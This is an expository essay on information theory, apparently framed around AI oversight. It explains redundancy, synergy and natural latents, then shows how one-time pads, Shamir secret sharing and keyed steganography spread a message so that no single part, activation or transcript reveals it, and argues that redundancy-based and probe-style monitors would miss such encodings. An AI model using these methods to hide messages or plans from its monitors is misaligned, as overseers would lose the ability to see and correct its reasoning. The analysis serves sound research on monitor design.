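# Secret Sharing, Encryption and Steganography as Synergistic Encodings That Redundancy-Based Monitoring Misses

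## Redundancy, synergy and the kind of monitor at issue

Secret sharing, encryption and steganography keep a message from people who can see the data that carry it. Secret sharing splits the message into pieces that reveal it only when enough of them are combined. Encryption turns it into a ciphertext that only someone with the key can read, and steganography hides it inside output that looks innocent. Each method can encode a message in a combination of parts, such as a ciphertext and its key, so that each part alone reveals nothing about it. In information theory, this is synergistic information. Its opposite is redundant information, which an observer can read from any one of several places.

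The distinction between redundancy and synergy matters for overseeing AI systems. People monitor these systems by dividing them into parts, such as the activations of a neural network (the numbers it computes between input and output), the messages a system sends, or the transcripts of several AI agents working on one task. Research on natural abstractions gives reasons to look for meaning in information that many parts repeat, but a message stored synergistically need not be repeated anywhere. Whether AI systems could or do store plans this way is a separate, largely empirical question.

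### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty about the value of a variable. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right. A two-headed coin has zero entropy because it always lands heads.

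Conditional entropy, H(S|X), is the average uncertainty about S that remains once X is known. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about S: I(S;X) = H(S) − H(S|X). John Wentworth, the independent researcher who developed the natural abstractions programme, uses the example of a coin flip and a slip of paper that records it in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*. If the record is always right, the mutual information between the slip and the coin is 1 bit. If the record is wrong one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits. If the slip is filled in by someone who hasn't looked at the coin, the mutual information is zero.

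If the mutual information between X and S is zero, no value of X changes the probabilities of S, so no analysis of X alone can recover anything about S. High mutual information does not guarantee that S can be recovered in practice, because it measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review and critique of Wentworth's programme, gives the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to compute and reversible in principle but infeasible to undo. The scrambled version has the greatest possible mutual information with the original but is of no practical help in recovering it.

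Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is the information that X and Y share for someone who already knows Z. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it twice. The two flips share 0.32 bits, because a head on the first makes a head on the second more likely. For an observer who knows which coin was drawn, the flips share zero bits, because the first flip no longer helps predict the second.

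### Three copies and an XOR

If three places, X, Y and Z, each store the same random bit, they are fully redundant. Any one of them gives the whole bit, so it can still be recovered if any two are lost.

Now flip two fair coins independently, call the results X and Y, and let Z be 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. This operation is the exclusive or, written Z = X XOR Y. Four cases are equally likely:

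| X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

An observer who learns that X is 0 can rule out the bottom two rows. Z is 0 in one of the remaining rows and 1 in the other, so the uncertainty about Z is still a full bit. The same holds if X is 1, so H(Z|X) = 1 and I(Z;X) = 1 − 1 = 0. By symmetry, I(Z;Y) = 0. An observer who learns both X and Y is left with a single row, so H(Z|X,Y) = 0 and I(Z;X,Y) = 1 bit.

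| Quantity, in bits | Three copies | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| I(Z;X) | 1 | 0 |
| I(Z;Y) | 1 | 0 |
| I(Z;X,Y) | 1 | 1 |
| I(X;Y) | 1 | 0 |
| I(X;Y), for someone who knows Z | 0 | 1 |

The I(X;Y) row shows that X and Y are independent, so comparing them for shared content also finds nothing. They become related only once Z is known, which reverses the pattern of the two coins in the bag. If Z is a message, X and Y are the two shares in the smallest secret-sharing scheme. Most real data lie somewhere between copies and XOR, and partial information decomposition attempts to measure how much redundancy and synergy a set of variables holds.

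### Abstraction as repeated information

Wentworth started by asking why some concepts are good ones. In his view, a good abstraction is information that appears in many places. His example in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* is the pencil. A person can learn from any of the world's many pencils that pencils are usually wood around a graphite core, then use that knowledge to predict what the next one is made of. A spinning gear is a smaller-scale example. Any small patch of its metal gives a precise estimate of the rotation speed, which predicts the motion of every other patch.

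He made the idea precise with a procedure of repeated resampling. Each step discards the value of one variable in a large set and draws a new value from that variable's distribution given all the others. The next step does the same with a different variable. Any information that survives must have been present in the other variables at every step. The coin and its accurate slip of paper restore each other indefinitely, but if the slip is wrong one time in ten, nearly all the information about the original flip is gone after a hundred steps.

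According to Chan, Lang and Jenner, the argument that only a little information survives rests on three features of the physical world. Interactions are local, so information has to pass through many intermediate layers to reach a distant place. Each layer adds noise, and chaos amplifies it. The exact motion of one atom in the gear is soon lost, for example, while the rotation speed persists. They call the claim that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information the Redundant Information Hypothesis. They distinguish it from the Universality Hypothesis, the claim that many different minds learn similar abstractions. They found both ideas plausible from examples, but warned against treating the theorems as strong support, since the theorems did not show that little information survives or that it comes in discrete concepts.

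### Mediators, redunds and natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) presents a later and cleaner version of the theory that doesn't use resampling. The parts are observed variables X₁, …, Xₙ, and latents are further variables that a model uses to explain them. Two properties of latents are important here.

A latent Λ is a mediator if the parts are independent given its value. For example, the bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because once someone knows the bias, earlier rolls don't help them predict later ones. For two parts X₁ and X₂, the approximate version requires the conditional mutual information I(X₁;X₂|Λ) to be at most some small error ε.

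A latent is a redund if every part determines it on its own. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which a viewer can tell from any small patch of the frame. The approximate condition is H(Λ|Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i, so an observer who sees any single part has at most ε bits of uncertainty about the latent.

A natural latent is a quantity that can be determined from any one part of a system and given which the parts are independent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where the parts are well-separated regions of the container. A measurement in any one region gives the temperature, and the detailed motions of the molecules in different regions are independent given that temperature. An exact natural latent exists only where the parts agree on some quantity with certainty and are otherwise independent.

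A variable can meet the mediation condition without meeting the redundancy condition, as the two coins in the bag show. The identity of the coin is a perfect mediator between flips, but it is a poor redund because one flip leaves 0.47 bits of doubt about which coin it was. Treating several flips as one larger part, a block, reduces that doubt to 0.14 bits for a block of three and 0.04 bits for a block of five. The identity of the coin therefore comes close to being a natural latent over two blocks of five flips.

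Wentworth and Lorell recommend this sort of grouping, and *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* shows how much difference it can make. In its test case of 24 noisy measurements of one quantity, a single measurement gave about 2.1 bits less information than all 24 together, whereas leaving out one measurement lost only 0.03 bits. The post therefore separates strong redundancy, where any one part is enough, from weak redundancy, where all the parts but one are enough. The definition of a redund requires the strong form.

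### What the theorems establish

The central theorem is that a mediator determines every redund over the same parts. The proof is short in the exact case with two parts. Given the mediator's value, X₁ and X₂ are independent. The redund is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, and two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. So the redund has just one value for each value of the mediator.

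The theorem allows for error, as it must to apply to measured data. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two medians nearly always match, and the second batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. Because the bias mediates exactly between the two batches, the theorem implies that it determines the first median to within twice 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

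Since a natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, any two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so they are the same variable under different labels. This result has interested people who want to understand AI systems. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two parts of the world but have different internal models. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent mediates between the same two parts, then Bob's latent determines Alice's, whatever else it contains.

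Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. X₁ is trivially a mediator between X₁ and X₂, and so is X₂, so Bob can use either as his latent. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers every choice Bob could make, her latent has to follow from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to a concept that no single part determines.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* illustrates the hope with a neural network in Bob's place. Alice models a string of numbers as rolls of a biased die. The network predicts the numbers equally well, but its internals are a mess. Suppose a researcher finds directions in its activations that mediate between the first hundred numbers and the second hundred, and that can be estimated from either hundred alone. Those directions must then encode what Alice calls the bias, so the researcher has located a human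 concept inside the network. The same method might locate the concepts people use to express their values. The post describes the conditions as a fairly low-level tool, and says everyday concepts such as cars and trees will probably need more complicated structures built out of several natural latents.

The guarantee also depends on Alice and Bob agreeing how to divide the world into parts, and on the latent being a deterministic function of those parts, up to a small error. A looser, stochastic version lets the latent keep some randomness of its own. Wentworth and Lorell once thought they had proved that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too. An update to the forum version of *Natural Latents* withdraws that proof because of a fatal flaw and lists the problem as open. The theorems above don't depend on the proof, but how widely they apply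 is less certain than it seemed.

More fundamentally, the mathematics doesn't force a capable system to use natural latents internally. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Wentworth himself said that an optimal strategy could "encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt everything on the way out", with only noise in between. He did not expect to find this in practice, because he thought that training and evolution favour solutions that still work when the data or the parameters change a little. This conjecture about how systems develop may well be right for most of what a network learns, but it is less reassuring about a system under pressure to conceal something.

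### Part-by-part and joint monitors

A part-by-part monitor either estimates I(S;Xᵢ), the information about S in one part at a time, or looks for information repeated across parts by searching for a latent Λ that satisfies H(Λ|Xᵢ) ≤ ε. A joint monitor estimates the information in combinations of parts, such as I(S;X₁,X₂). Both monitors can find a bit that is copied three times. In the XOR example, every test the part-by-part monitor can run on X and Y gives exactly zero, while the joint monitor finds the full bit.

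The kind of monitor depends on how its designer divides the variables into blocks. If X and Y are in the same block, a monitor that inspects one block at a time inspects them together. Chan, Lang and Jenner raise the same difficulty for the theory as a whole. In their example, two particles are always either both to the right of the origin or both to the left, so each position gives information about the other. Describing the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles removes the redundancy. Physicists use both descriptions, and the theory does not determine which is correct.

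"Redundancy-based monitoring" is mostly a proposal drawn from this theory, not an established practice. Even the sketch in *Why Care About Natural Latents?* does not quite describe it, because the parts there are pieces of the outside world and the latent is in the activations. A redundancy-based monitor would apply the same test to the AI system itself, with its activations or messages as the parts.

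The probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations, is the closest tool in common use to a part-by-part monitor. How close it comes depends on which activations it reads and how it combines them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) sets out three views of where networks keep information: in individual neurons, in linear subspaces (weighted combinations of neurons), or in arbitrary non-linear form. A probe on one neuron is a part-by-part monitor. A linear probe on a whole layer combines neurons only as a weighted sum, so it largely fails on XOR. Logistic regression, a common way to train such a probe, assigns a probability of one half to all four rows of the XOR table, and no linear cut-off can classify more than three of the four correctly. A non-linear probe that reads both neurons can easily learn the rule.

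Even that probe is a part-by-part monitor at a larger scale if it reads one layer or one agent at a time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes a language model's activations in ordinary prose. This method, too, cannot recover a message from activations that have no mutual information with that message.

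Probes of small components often work, partly because trained networks are highly redundant. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) kept random subsets of neurons active in the last hidden layer of wide image classifiers and set the rest of that layer to zero.

Large enough subsets carried the information of the full layer plus some independent noise, and the error fell towards its limit roughly with the square root of the subset's size. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) cites a similar finding that dropping random neurons from the intermediate layers of pretrained networks hardly lowers accuracy. These results concern the information a network needs for its own task, such as the category of an image. A layer can hold that information many times over and still have room for other information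 that can't be recovered from any single neuron.

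## Three constructions that leave a message in no single part

The XOR table in the previous section spread one bit across two others. The same operation works on messages of any length, and cryptographers have used it since Gilbert Vernam patented a cipher based on it in the early twentieth century. The one-time pad, which grew out of Vernam's cipher, divides a message between a ciphertext and a key. Shamir's scheme divides it among any number of holders, and keyed steganography divides it between a key and an innocent-looking text. Mathematicians have proved exactly how much an observer can learn from one part in each case.

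### The one-time pad

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the message 1011. They met earlier and flipped a coin four times to make a key, 0110. Alice XORs the message with the key, one bit at a time.

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Key | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ciphertext | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Bob does the same with the ciphertext and the key, and he recovers 1011 because flipping a bit twice restores it.

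Suppose Eve intercepts the ciphertext 1101. She knows the method and has unlimited computing power, so she tries all sixteen possible keys. The key 1101 gives the message 0000, the key 0010 gives 1111, and each of the sixteen possible messages appears exactly once. Since the key came from fair coin flips, Eve has no reason to prefer one key to another.

The proof makes this precise. Call the message M, the key K and the ciphertext C. For any message m and any ciphertext c, exactly one key turns m into c, namely m XOR c. Every key has probability 1/16 whatever the message is, so P(C=c|M=m) = 1/16 for every m. The overall probability P(C=c) is therefore also 1/16. By Bayes' theorem,

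P(M=m|C=c) = P(M=m) × (1/16) ÷ (1/16) = P(M=m).

Seeing the ciphertext doesn't change Eve's probabilities for the message, so I(M;C) = 0. The proof doesn't assume that all messages are equally likely. If Eve was 90% sure that Alice would send 1011, she is still 90% sure.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon called this property perfect secrecy. He assumed that the enemy knows which system Alice and Bob are using and lacks only the key. He thought this assumption pessimistic but realistic, since people tend to find out about a system eventually. The result therefore also applies to a monitor that knows the encoding method but not the key.

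Like the ciphertext alone, the key alone reveals nothing about the message. Alice and Bob flipped their coins before Alice chose a message, so I(M;K) = 0. The key and ciphertext together determine the message, so the one-time pad is a 2-of-2 secret-sharing scheme with the key and ciphertext as its shares. The shares are interchangeable. If the coins had come up 1101, the same message would have produced the ciphertext 0110.

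The drawback is the length of the key. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Each key must turn different messages into different ciphertexts, or Bob could not decrypt them, so sixteen messages need at least sixteen ciphertexts. Each message must also be able to produce every one of those ciphertexts, or some ciphertext would rule that message out. A single key turns 1011 into only one ciphertext, so producing all sixteen takes at least sixteen keys. A three-bit key has only eight possible values, so any ciphertext would rule out at least half the messages.

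Alice needs less key for predictable messages because she can compress them first. Shannon showed that one bit of key then hides one bit of message information, and that no system can do better. He thought perfect secrecy could be useful for correspondence between the highest levels of command, or when there are very few possible messages, such as a choice between "yes" and "no", which needs one bit of key.

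Stinson (1995), in *Cryptography*, a standard textbook, adds that Alice can use each key only once. Suppose she encrypts a second message, 0011, with the same key, 0110. The new ciphertext is 0101. Each ciphertext on its own is still independent of its message, but Eve can XOR the two ciphertexts. The key cancels out, leaving 1000, the XOR of the two messages, so she knows that they differ only in the first bit. If all messages are equally likely, she learns 4 of the 8 bits of information in the two messages.

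The key also has to be uniformly random. If each key bit is 1 only one time in ten, the ciphertext is a copy of the message with about one bit in ten wrong, like the unreliable slip of paper in the previous section. Eve then learns 0.53 bits about each message bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

### More than two shares

XOR can divide a message among any number of holders. To make n shares, a dealer generates n − 1 random strings as long as the message and gives one to each holder except the last, who gets the message XORed with all of those strings. For three holders and the message 1011, the dealer might flip coins to get 0110 and 1100. The third share is then 1011 XOR 0110 XOR 1100 = 0001. XORing all three shares cancels the random strings and leaves 1011.

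Any two of the three shares reveal nothing about the message. The holders of 0110 and 1100 have only random bits that the dealer chose independently of the message. The holders of 0110 and 0001 can cancel the first random string, but this leaves them with the message XORed with 1100, which is a one-time pad ciphertext whose key they don't have. The same argument works for any n, so a group that lacks even one share learns nothing. With ten shares, a monitor could examine every group of nine and still get zero bits of information about the message.

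This is an n-of-n scheme, and losing one share destroys the message. Rauh (2017), in *Secret Sharing and Shared Information*, describes a version that tolerates a loss. A dealer wants any two of three people to be able to recover a one-bit secret S, and flips three coins, Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. The three people receive:

| Holder | First bit | Second bit |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Y₁ | Y₂ XOR S |
| Ben | Y₂ | Y₃ XOR S |
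| Cal | Y₃ | Y₁ XOR S |

Ann has the secret S XORed with Y₂, and Ben has Y₂, so together they can recover S. Ben and Cal can recover it the same way with Y₃, and Cal and Ann with Y₁. Any one of them alone sees only two fair coin flips. But each person must store two bits for a one-bit secret, and in schemes of this type the storage grows quickly as more people join.

### Shamir's threshold scheme

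*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with an old puzzle that shows how bad this growth can be. Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of them can open. Two different groups can't lack the key to the same lock, because together they contain at least six people, who must be able to open every lock. There are 462 ways to choose five scientists out of eleven, so the cabinet needs 462 locks. Each scientist needs a key for every group of five that leaves them out, or 252 keys.

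Shamir's scheme uses a curve instead of locks. In the simplest case, the curve is a straight line. The dealer uses the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis as the secret, and hands out other points on the line as shares. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, but one share does not, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

The scheme does its arithmetic modulo a prime number, so that numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. Take the prime 11, so that every number is one of 0 to 10 and 15 becomes 4. Let the secret be 7. The dealer picks a random slope, say 4, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 4x. The four shares are its values at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4:

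| Share | Calculation | Value modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 + 8 = 15 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 + 12 = 19 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 + 16 = 23 | 1 |

This is a 2-of-4 scheme, so any two holders can recover the secret by finding the value of their line at x = 0. The line changes by the same amount at each step, so going back one step from share 1 gives f(0) = 2f(1) − f(2). Share 1 is 0 and share 2 is 4, so f(0) is −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

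Shares 3 and 4 work just as well. Their difference is 1 − 8 = −7, or 4 modulo 11, which is the slope. Going back three steps from share 3 gives 8 − 3 × 4 = −4, or 7 modulo 11, as before.

Now suppose that someone has only share 2, with the value 4. For each possible secret, they can work out the slope that would have produced their share:

| Secret | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
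| Slope | 2 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 8 |

For any single share, each possible secret fits with exactly one slope. The dealer chose the slope at random from all eleven values, so the share fits every secret equally well. The zero slope has to be among the choices, even though it makes every share equal to the secret. If the dealer excluded it, anyone holding a share of 4 would know that the secret wasn't 4.

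Without the wrap-around, share 2 would be 15. Because share 2 is the secret plus twice a whole number, its holder would know that the secret was odd. Modulo 11, doubling the eleven possible slopes gives all eleven numbers, odd and even, so share 2 no longer reveals whether the secret is odd or even.

For a general k-of-n scheme, the dealer replaces the line with a polynomial that has k − 1 random coefficients:

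f(x) = S + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p).

Here S is the secret and p is a prime larger than both S and n. The dealer picks each coefficient uniformly from 0 to p − 1, and the shares are f(1), f(2), …, f(n). Any k points determine a polynomial of this form, just as two points determine a line and three determine a parabola. Any k holders can therefore reconstruct f and compute f(0) = S.

A group of k − 1 holders is one point short of determining the polynomial. If they guess a value for the secret, they add a point at x = 0, and exactly one polynomial of degree less than k passes through that point and their own shares. Each guess therefore fits exactly one of the pᵏ⁻¹ equally likely choices of the random coefficients, so the probability of the observed shares is 1/pᵏ⁻¹ whatever the secret is. By Bayes' theorem, the holders' probabilities for the secret stay the same after they see the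 shares, as with the one-time pad. In a 3-of-n scheme, even a monitor that examines every pair of shares separately learns nothing about the secret.

Shamir designed the scheme to protect encryption keys. Keeping one copy of a key risks losing it, and keeping several copies makes it easier to steal. With 2k − 1 shares and a threshold of k, the owner can lose k − 1 shares and still recover the key, while a thief who steals k − 1 shares learns nothing about it. The scheme can also give some people more weight than others. In Shamir's example, signing a company cheque takes three shares. Each executive holds one share, each vice-president two and the president three, so the president can sign alone but a vice-president needs a colleague.

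The mathematician George Blakley independently published a different threshold scheme in the same year. In his version, the secret is one coordinate of a point in space, and each share is a plane that passes through that point. Three planes generally meet at a single point, so three holders can find it. Shamir considered this method somewhat less efficient than his own, in which no share is larger than the original data.

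### Hiding that there is a message

The one-time pad hides a message's content, but an observer can still see that someone has sent a ciphertext. In *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984), two prisoners want to plan an escape, but the warden reads all their letters and will put them both in solitary confinement if he sees anything that looks encrypted. They need letters that carry the plan but look ordinary to him.

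Simmons found a way to hide messages in authentication codes, the extra bits that let a recipient check who sent a message. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, a later paper by Simmons, summarises the trade-off. The sender can use some of the authentication bits for a hidden message, but protection against forgery falls by the same number of bits. The visible message doesn't change. With ten authentication bits, for example, a forger has about 1 chance in 1,024 of passing the check. If the sender uses four of those bits for a hidden message, the forger's chance rises to about 1 in 64.

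Shannon had left concealment out of his theory because he thought it mainly a psychological problem. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated it as a statistical one. The warden sees a text and has to decide whether it is a cover, which is ordinary innocent output, or a stegotext, which carries a hidden message. Let P_C(x) be the probability that an innocent sender produces the text x, and P_S(x) the probability that a sender with something to hide produces it. Cachin measures security by the relative entropy, or divergence, between these distributions:

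D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)].

This is the average evidence, in bits, that an innocent text gives the warden in favour of its innocence. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and Cachin calls a system with zero divergence perfectly secure. Against such a system, any test the warden uses will accuse innocent and guilty senders at the same rate, however much computing power he has.

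Coin flips make the simplest cover. Suppose the prisoners play a game by post, and the rules require Alice to send Bob four flips of a fair coin. An innocent letter contains each of the sixteen possible strings with probability 1/16. If Alice wants to send 1011 and shares the key 0110 with Bob, she can XOR the two and report the result, 1101, as her flips. Because the key is random, her stegotext is also equally likely to be any of the sixteen strings. Every ratio in the formula is therefore 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the divergence is 0.

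Without the key, the letters might differ slightly from honest flips. Suppose Alice sends 100 bits of an unencrypted message, and each bit is independently a 1 with probability 0.55. The divergence is about 0.007 bits per flip, or 0.72 bits for the letter. Whatever test the warden uses, if he accepts accusing one innocent letter in twenty, he will still miss at least 49% of the letters that carry a message. This limit gets weaker as letters get longer, because the divergence grows in proportion to their length.

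Hiding that a message exists is separate from keeping its content secret. Suppose all sixteen messages are equally likely and Alice writes her message straight into the letter as if it were coin flips. The divergence is still zero, so the warden cannot tell whether there is a hidden message. But if he guesses that there is one and knows the method, he can read it. Here I(M;T) = H(M), where T is the stegotext. The shared key provides secrecy by bringing I(M;T) down to zero, for the same reason as in the one-time pad.

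The result for coin flips also depends on knowing the exact distribution of innocent output. Cachin shows that secure schemes exist for other covers if their distributions meet certain conditions, and gives a universal scheme that doesn't require the cover's distribution in advance. Ordinary prose is much harder to imitate than coin flips because nobody can write down the exact probability of every letter a prisoner might send. A language model does, however, supply such probabilities for its own text.

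### The relation they share

In all three constructions, a message M is divided between two parts, A and B, that satisfy the same equations:

I(M;A) = I(M;B) = 0 and I(M;A,B) = H(M).

| Construction | A | B | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time pad | Key, 0110 | Ciphertext, 1101 | A XOR B = 1011 |
| Shamir's scheme, 2-of-4 | Share 1, value 0 | Share 2, value 4 | 2A − B = 7 (mod 11) |
| Steganography with coin flips | Key, 0110 | Stegotext, 1101 | A XOR B = 1011 |

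The rows for the one-time pad and steganography contain the same numbers. Only the setting differs. A string of random bits stands out in a letter but looks normal in a list of coin flips. A monitor that reads the stegotext and separately inspects the place where Alice keeps her key is like someone looking at two Shamir shares one at a time.

Rauh generalizes these equations to any number of parts. A secret-sharing scheme specifies which groups of holders can recover the secret S. If X_G stands for all the shares that a group G holds, a perfect scheme satisfies H(S|X_G) = 0 for every group that can recover the secret and H(S|X_G) = H(S) for every group that can't, so no group learns only part of it. Such schemes exist for any choice of groups, as long as adding a member never stops a group from recovering the secret. For example, a dealer could let Ann and Ben recover a secret together, or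 Cal and Dee, while Ann and Cal together learn nothing about it. A monitor that compared only pairs that can't recover the secret, such as Ann and Cal, would not detect it.

A and B can satisfy the equations whether or not they are related to each other. In the XOR table they were independent because both values of the hidden bit were equally likely. Suppose instead that Alice uses a one-time pad to send a one-bit answer that is "no", encoded as 0, nine times in ten. A 0 leaves the key bit unchanged, so the key and ciphertext match nine times in ten, and they share 0.53 bits. For an n-bit message, the shared information is I(A;B) = n − H(M), which is zero when all messages are equally likely. An observer who compares many pairs of keys and ciphertexts could therefore notice that the messages are predictable, even though neither part alone gives any information about them.

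These schemes also have practical drawbacks. In a perfect scheme where every share is needed by some group, each share must be at least as large as the secret. To use a shared message, a system must either bring the shares together or do extra work to compute on them separately.

### Encryption with a short key

Most encryption in everyday use doesn't provide perfect secrecy, because it uses a short key for a long message. Shannon illustrated what this gives away with a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter of a message the same number of places along the alphabet. There are only 26 possible keys, so at the start an eavesdropper has 4.7 bits of uncertainty about which one the sender used. Shannon opened a book at random, enciphered a passage that began "creases to", and used tables of English letter frequencies to work out how the uncertainty fell:

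| Letters intercepted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty left, in bits | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

After four letters, only two readings were still plausible. After five there was one, because no other shift gave anything that looked like English.

Larger sets of keys delay this result without preventing it. A cipher that replaces letters according to an arbitrary rearrangement of the alphabet has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys. Shannon found that a 15-letter ciphertext usually has many possible readings, but that a text longer than about 50 letters nearly always has only one. He estimated the length needed for a single solution by dividing the uncertainty in the key by the redundancy of the language, which he put at about 2.3 bits per letter for English. By the same estimate, a modern 128-bit key would protect only about 55 letters of English from an eavesdropper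 with unlimited computing power.

Anyone who has the ciphertext and the key can recover the message, so someone with only the ciphertext can be no more uncertain about the message than about the key. The mutual information between message and ciphertext, I(M;C), is therefore at least H(M) − H(K), the entropy of the message minus that of the key. If the message contains a million bits of information and the key has 128 bits, the ciphertext alone gives at least 999,872 bits about the message. In the strict sense, hardly any of this information is synergistic, because almost all of it is in the ciphertext.

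Recovering the message by trying every key is impractical. A computer that tried a billion billion keys per second would take about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key. Stinson calls a system computationally secure if the best method of breaking it needs at least some very large number of operations. This is a weaker guarantee than perfect secrecy. Cryptographers judge practical ciphers by how well they have resisted attack, because nobody has proved that they can't be broken faster.

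Steganography also has a computational version, in which stegotexts may differ statistically from innocent texts as long as no feasible test can detect the difference. Cryptographers have proved that such schemes exist if one-way functions do. The one-way permutations of the previous section are one kind of one-way function. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but no one has proved this either.

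Someone can combine the two kinds of secrecy by encrypting a large file with a short key and splitting the key with Shamir's scheme. Fewer than k shares give no information about the key, but the encrypted file contains nearly all the information in the original, and only the computational difficulty of breaking the encryption protects it.

A monitor with ordinary computers cannot read a ciphertext made with a short key or one made with a one-time pad, and the two look much the same to it. A faster computer or a mathematical discovery might break the short-key cipher, but the only way to read the one-time pad ciphertext is to find the key.

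## What the natural-latent theorems report about these constructions

A natural latent is both a redund, meaning that every part determines it, and a mediator, meaning that the parts are independent given it. Wentworth and Lorell do not apply these conditions to secret sharing, but doing so takes only short calculations. The result depends mainly on whether recovering the secret takes every share. If it does, the only natural latent is a constant, which carries no information. If some shares can be lost, single shares have no natural latent, but large enough blocks of shares have one that contains the secret.

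### Schemes that need every share

In the XOR scheme with n holders and an m-bit secret whose values are all equally likely, any list of n m-bit strings could be the shares of exactly one secret, the XOR of the whole list. Each of the dealer's n − 1 random strings takes its listed value with probability 1/2ᵐ, and the secret has the required value with probability 1/2ᵐ, so every list has probability 1/2ᵐⁿ. Independent coin flips would give the same distribution, so the n shares are independent of one another.

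A variable that always equals zero is a mediator, since the shares are already independent. It is also a redund, because its value can be determined from any share, or without one. So a constant is an exact natural latent. Any two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so every natural latent over these shares is constant.

The secret fails both conditions. One share leaves all m bits of it uncertain. Knowing the secret makes the shares dependent, because any n − 1 of them then determine the last. If Bob models the shares as unrelated coin flips, he assigns them exactly the right probabilities, but nothing in his model corresponds to the secret.

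Allowing for error makes little difference. If each of two independent shares determines a latent to within ε bits, the theorem on mediators and redunds limits the latent's entropy to 2ε bits. For example, if the error is 0.01 bits, the latent can hold at most 0.02 bits. The same limit applies to the one-time pad and steganography with coin flips when all messages are equally likely, because both are 2-of-2 schemes.

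When some secrets are more likely than others, the shares are no longer quite independent. Their separate entropies add up to nm bits, but their joint entropy is only (n − 1)m + H(S) bits, with (n − 1)m from the random strings and H(S) from the secret. The difference, m − H(S), is their joint dependence, which is the same as for the one-time pad regardless of the number of holders. With three or more holders, any n − 1 shares are still fully independent, so an observer can detect this dependence only by examining all n together.

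Encryption with a short key gives a different result, because the key can be a natural latent. In Shannon's Caesar cipher example, five letters of ciphertext were enough to identify the key. If the two parts are the key and such a ciphertext, each part determines the key, and the parts are independent given the key because one of them is the key. The same holds in principle for a 128-bit key and an English text well over 55 letters long. No practical computer could work out the key from that ciphertext, but the theorems depend only on what the parts determine, not on how much computation it takes to find it.

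### Schemes that can lose a share

In Shamir's scheme with k between 2 and n − 1, any two shares are independent if all secrets are equally likely. In the 2-of-4 example modulo 11, each of the 121 combinations of secret and slope produces a different pair of values for shares 1 and 2. These pairs are equally likely, so knowing share 1 doesn't help predict share 2. Two independent shares can't both determine a quantity that varies, so every redund is constant.

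This time the constant is not a mediator, because any k shares determine all the others, so no exact natural latent exists over single shares. In the 2-of-4 example, each share has log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits of entropy, and the four entropies sum to 13.84 bits. The joint entropy of the shares is only 6.92 bits, the entropy of the secret and the slope, so their joint dependence is the difference, also 6.92 bits.

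The shares obey exact rules, such as f(3) = 2f(2) − f(1). For the shares 0, 4 and 8, this gives 8 = 2 × 4 − 0. But the rule connects three shares, whereas an exact natural latent requires a quantity that each share determines on its own.

An approximate natural latent would also be a poor one. Any two shares are independent, so a latent that every share determines to within ε bits has at most 2ε bits of entropy. In the 2-of-4 scheme, such a latent can account for at most 4ε bits of the dependence among the shares, leaving at least 6.92 − 4ε bits. Either ε or the remaining dependence must therefore be at least 1.38 bits, which is large for shares that hold 3.46 bits each.

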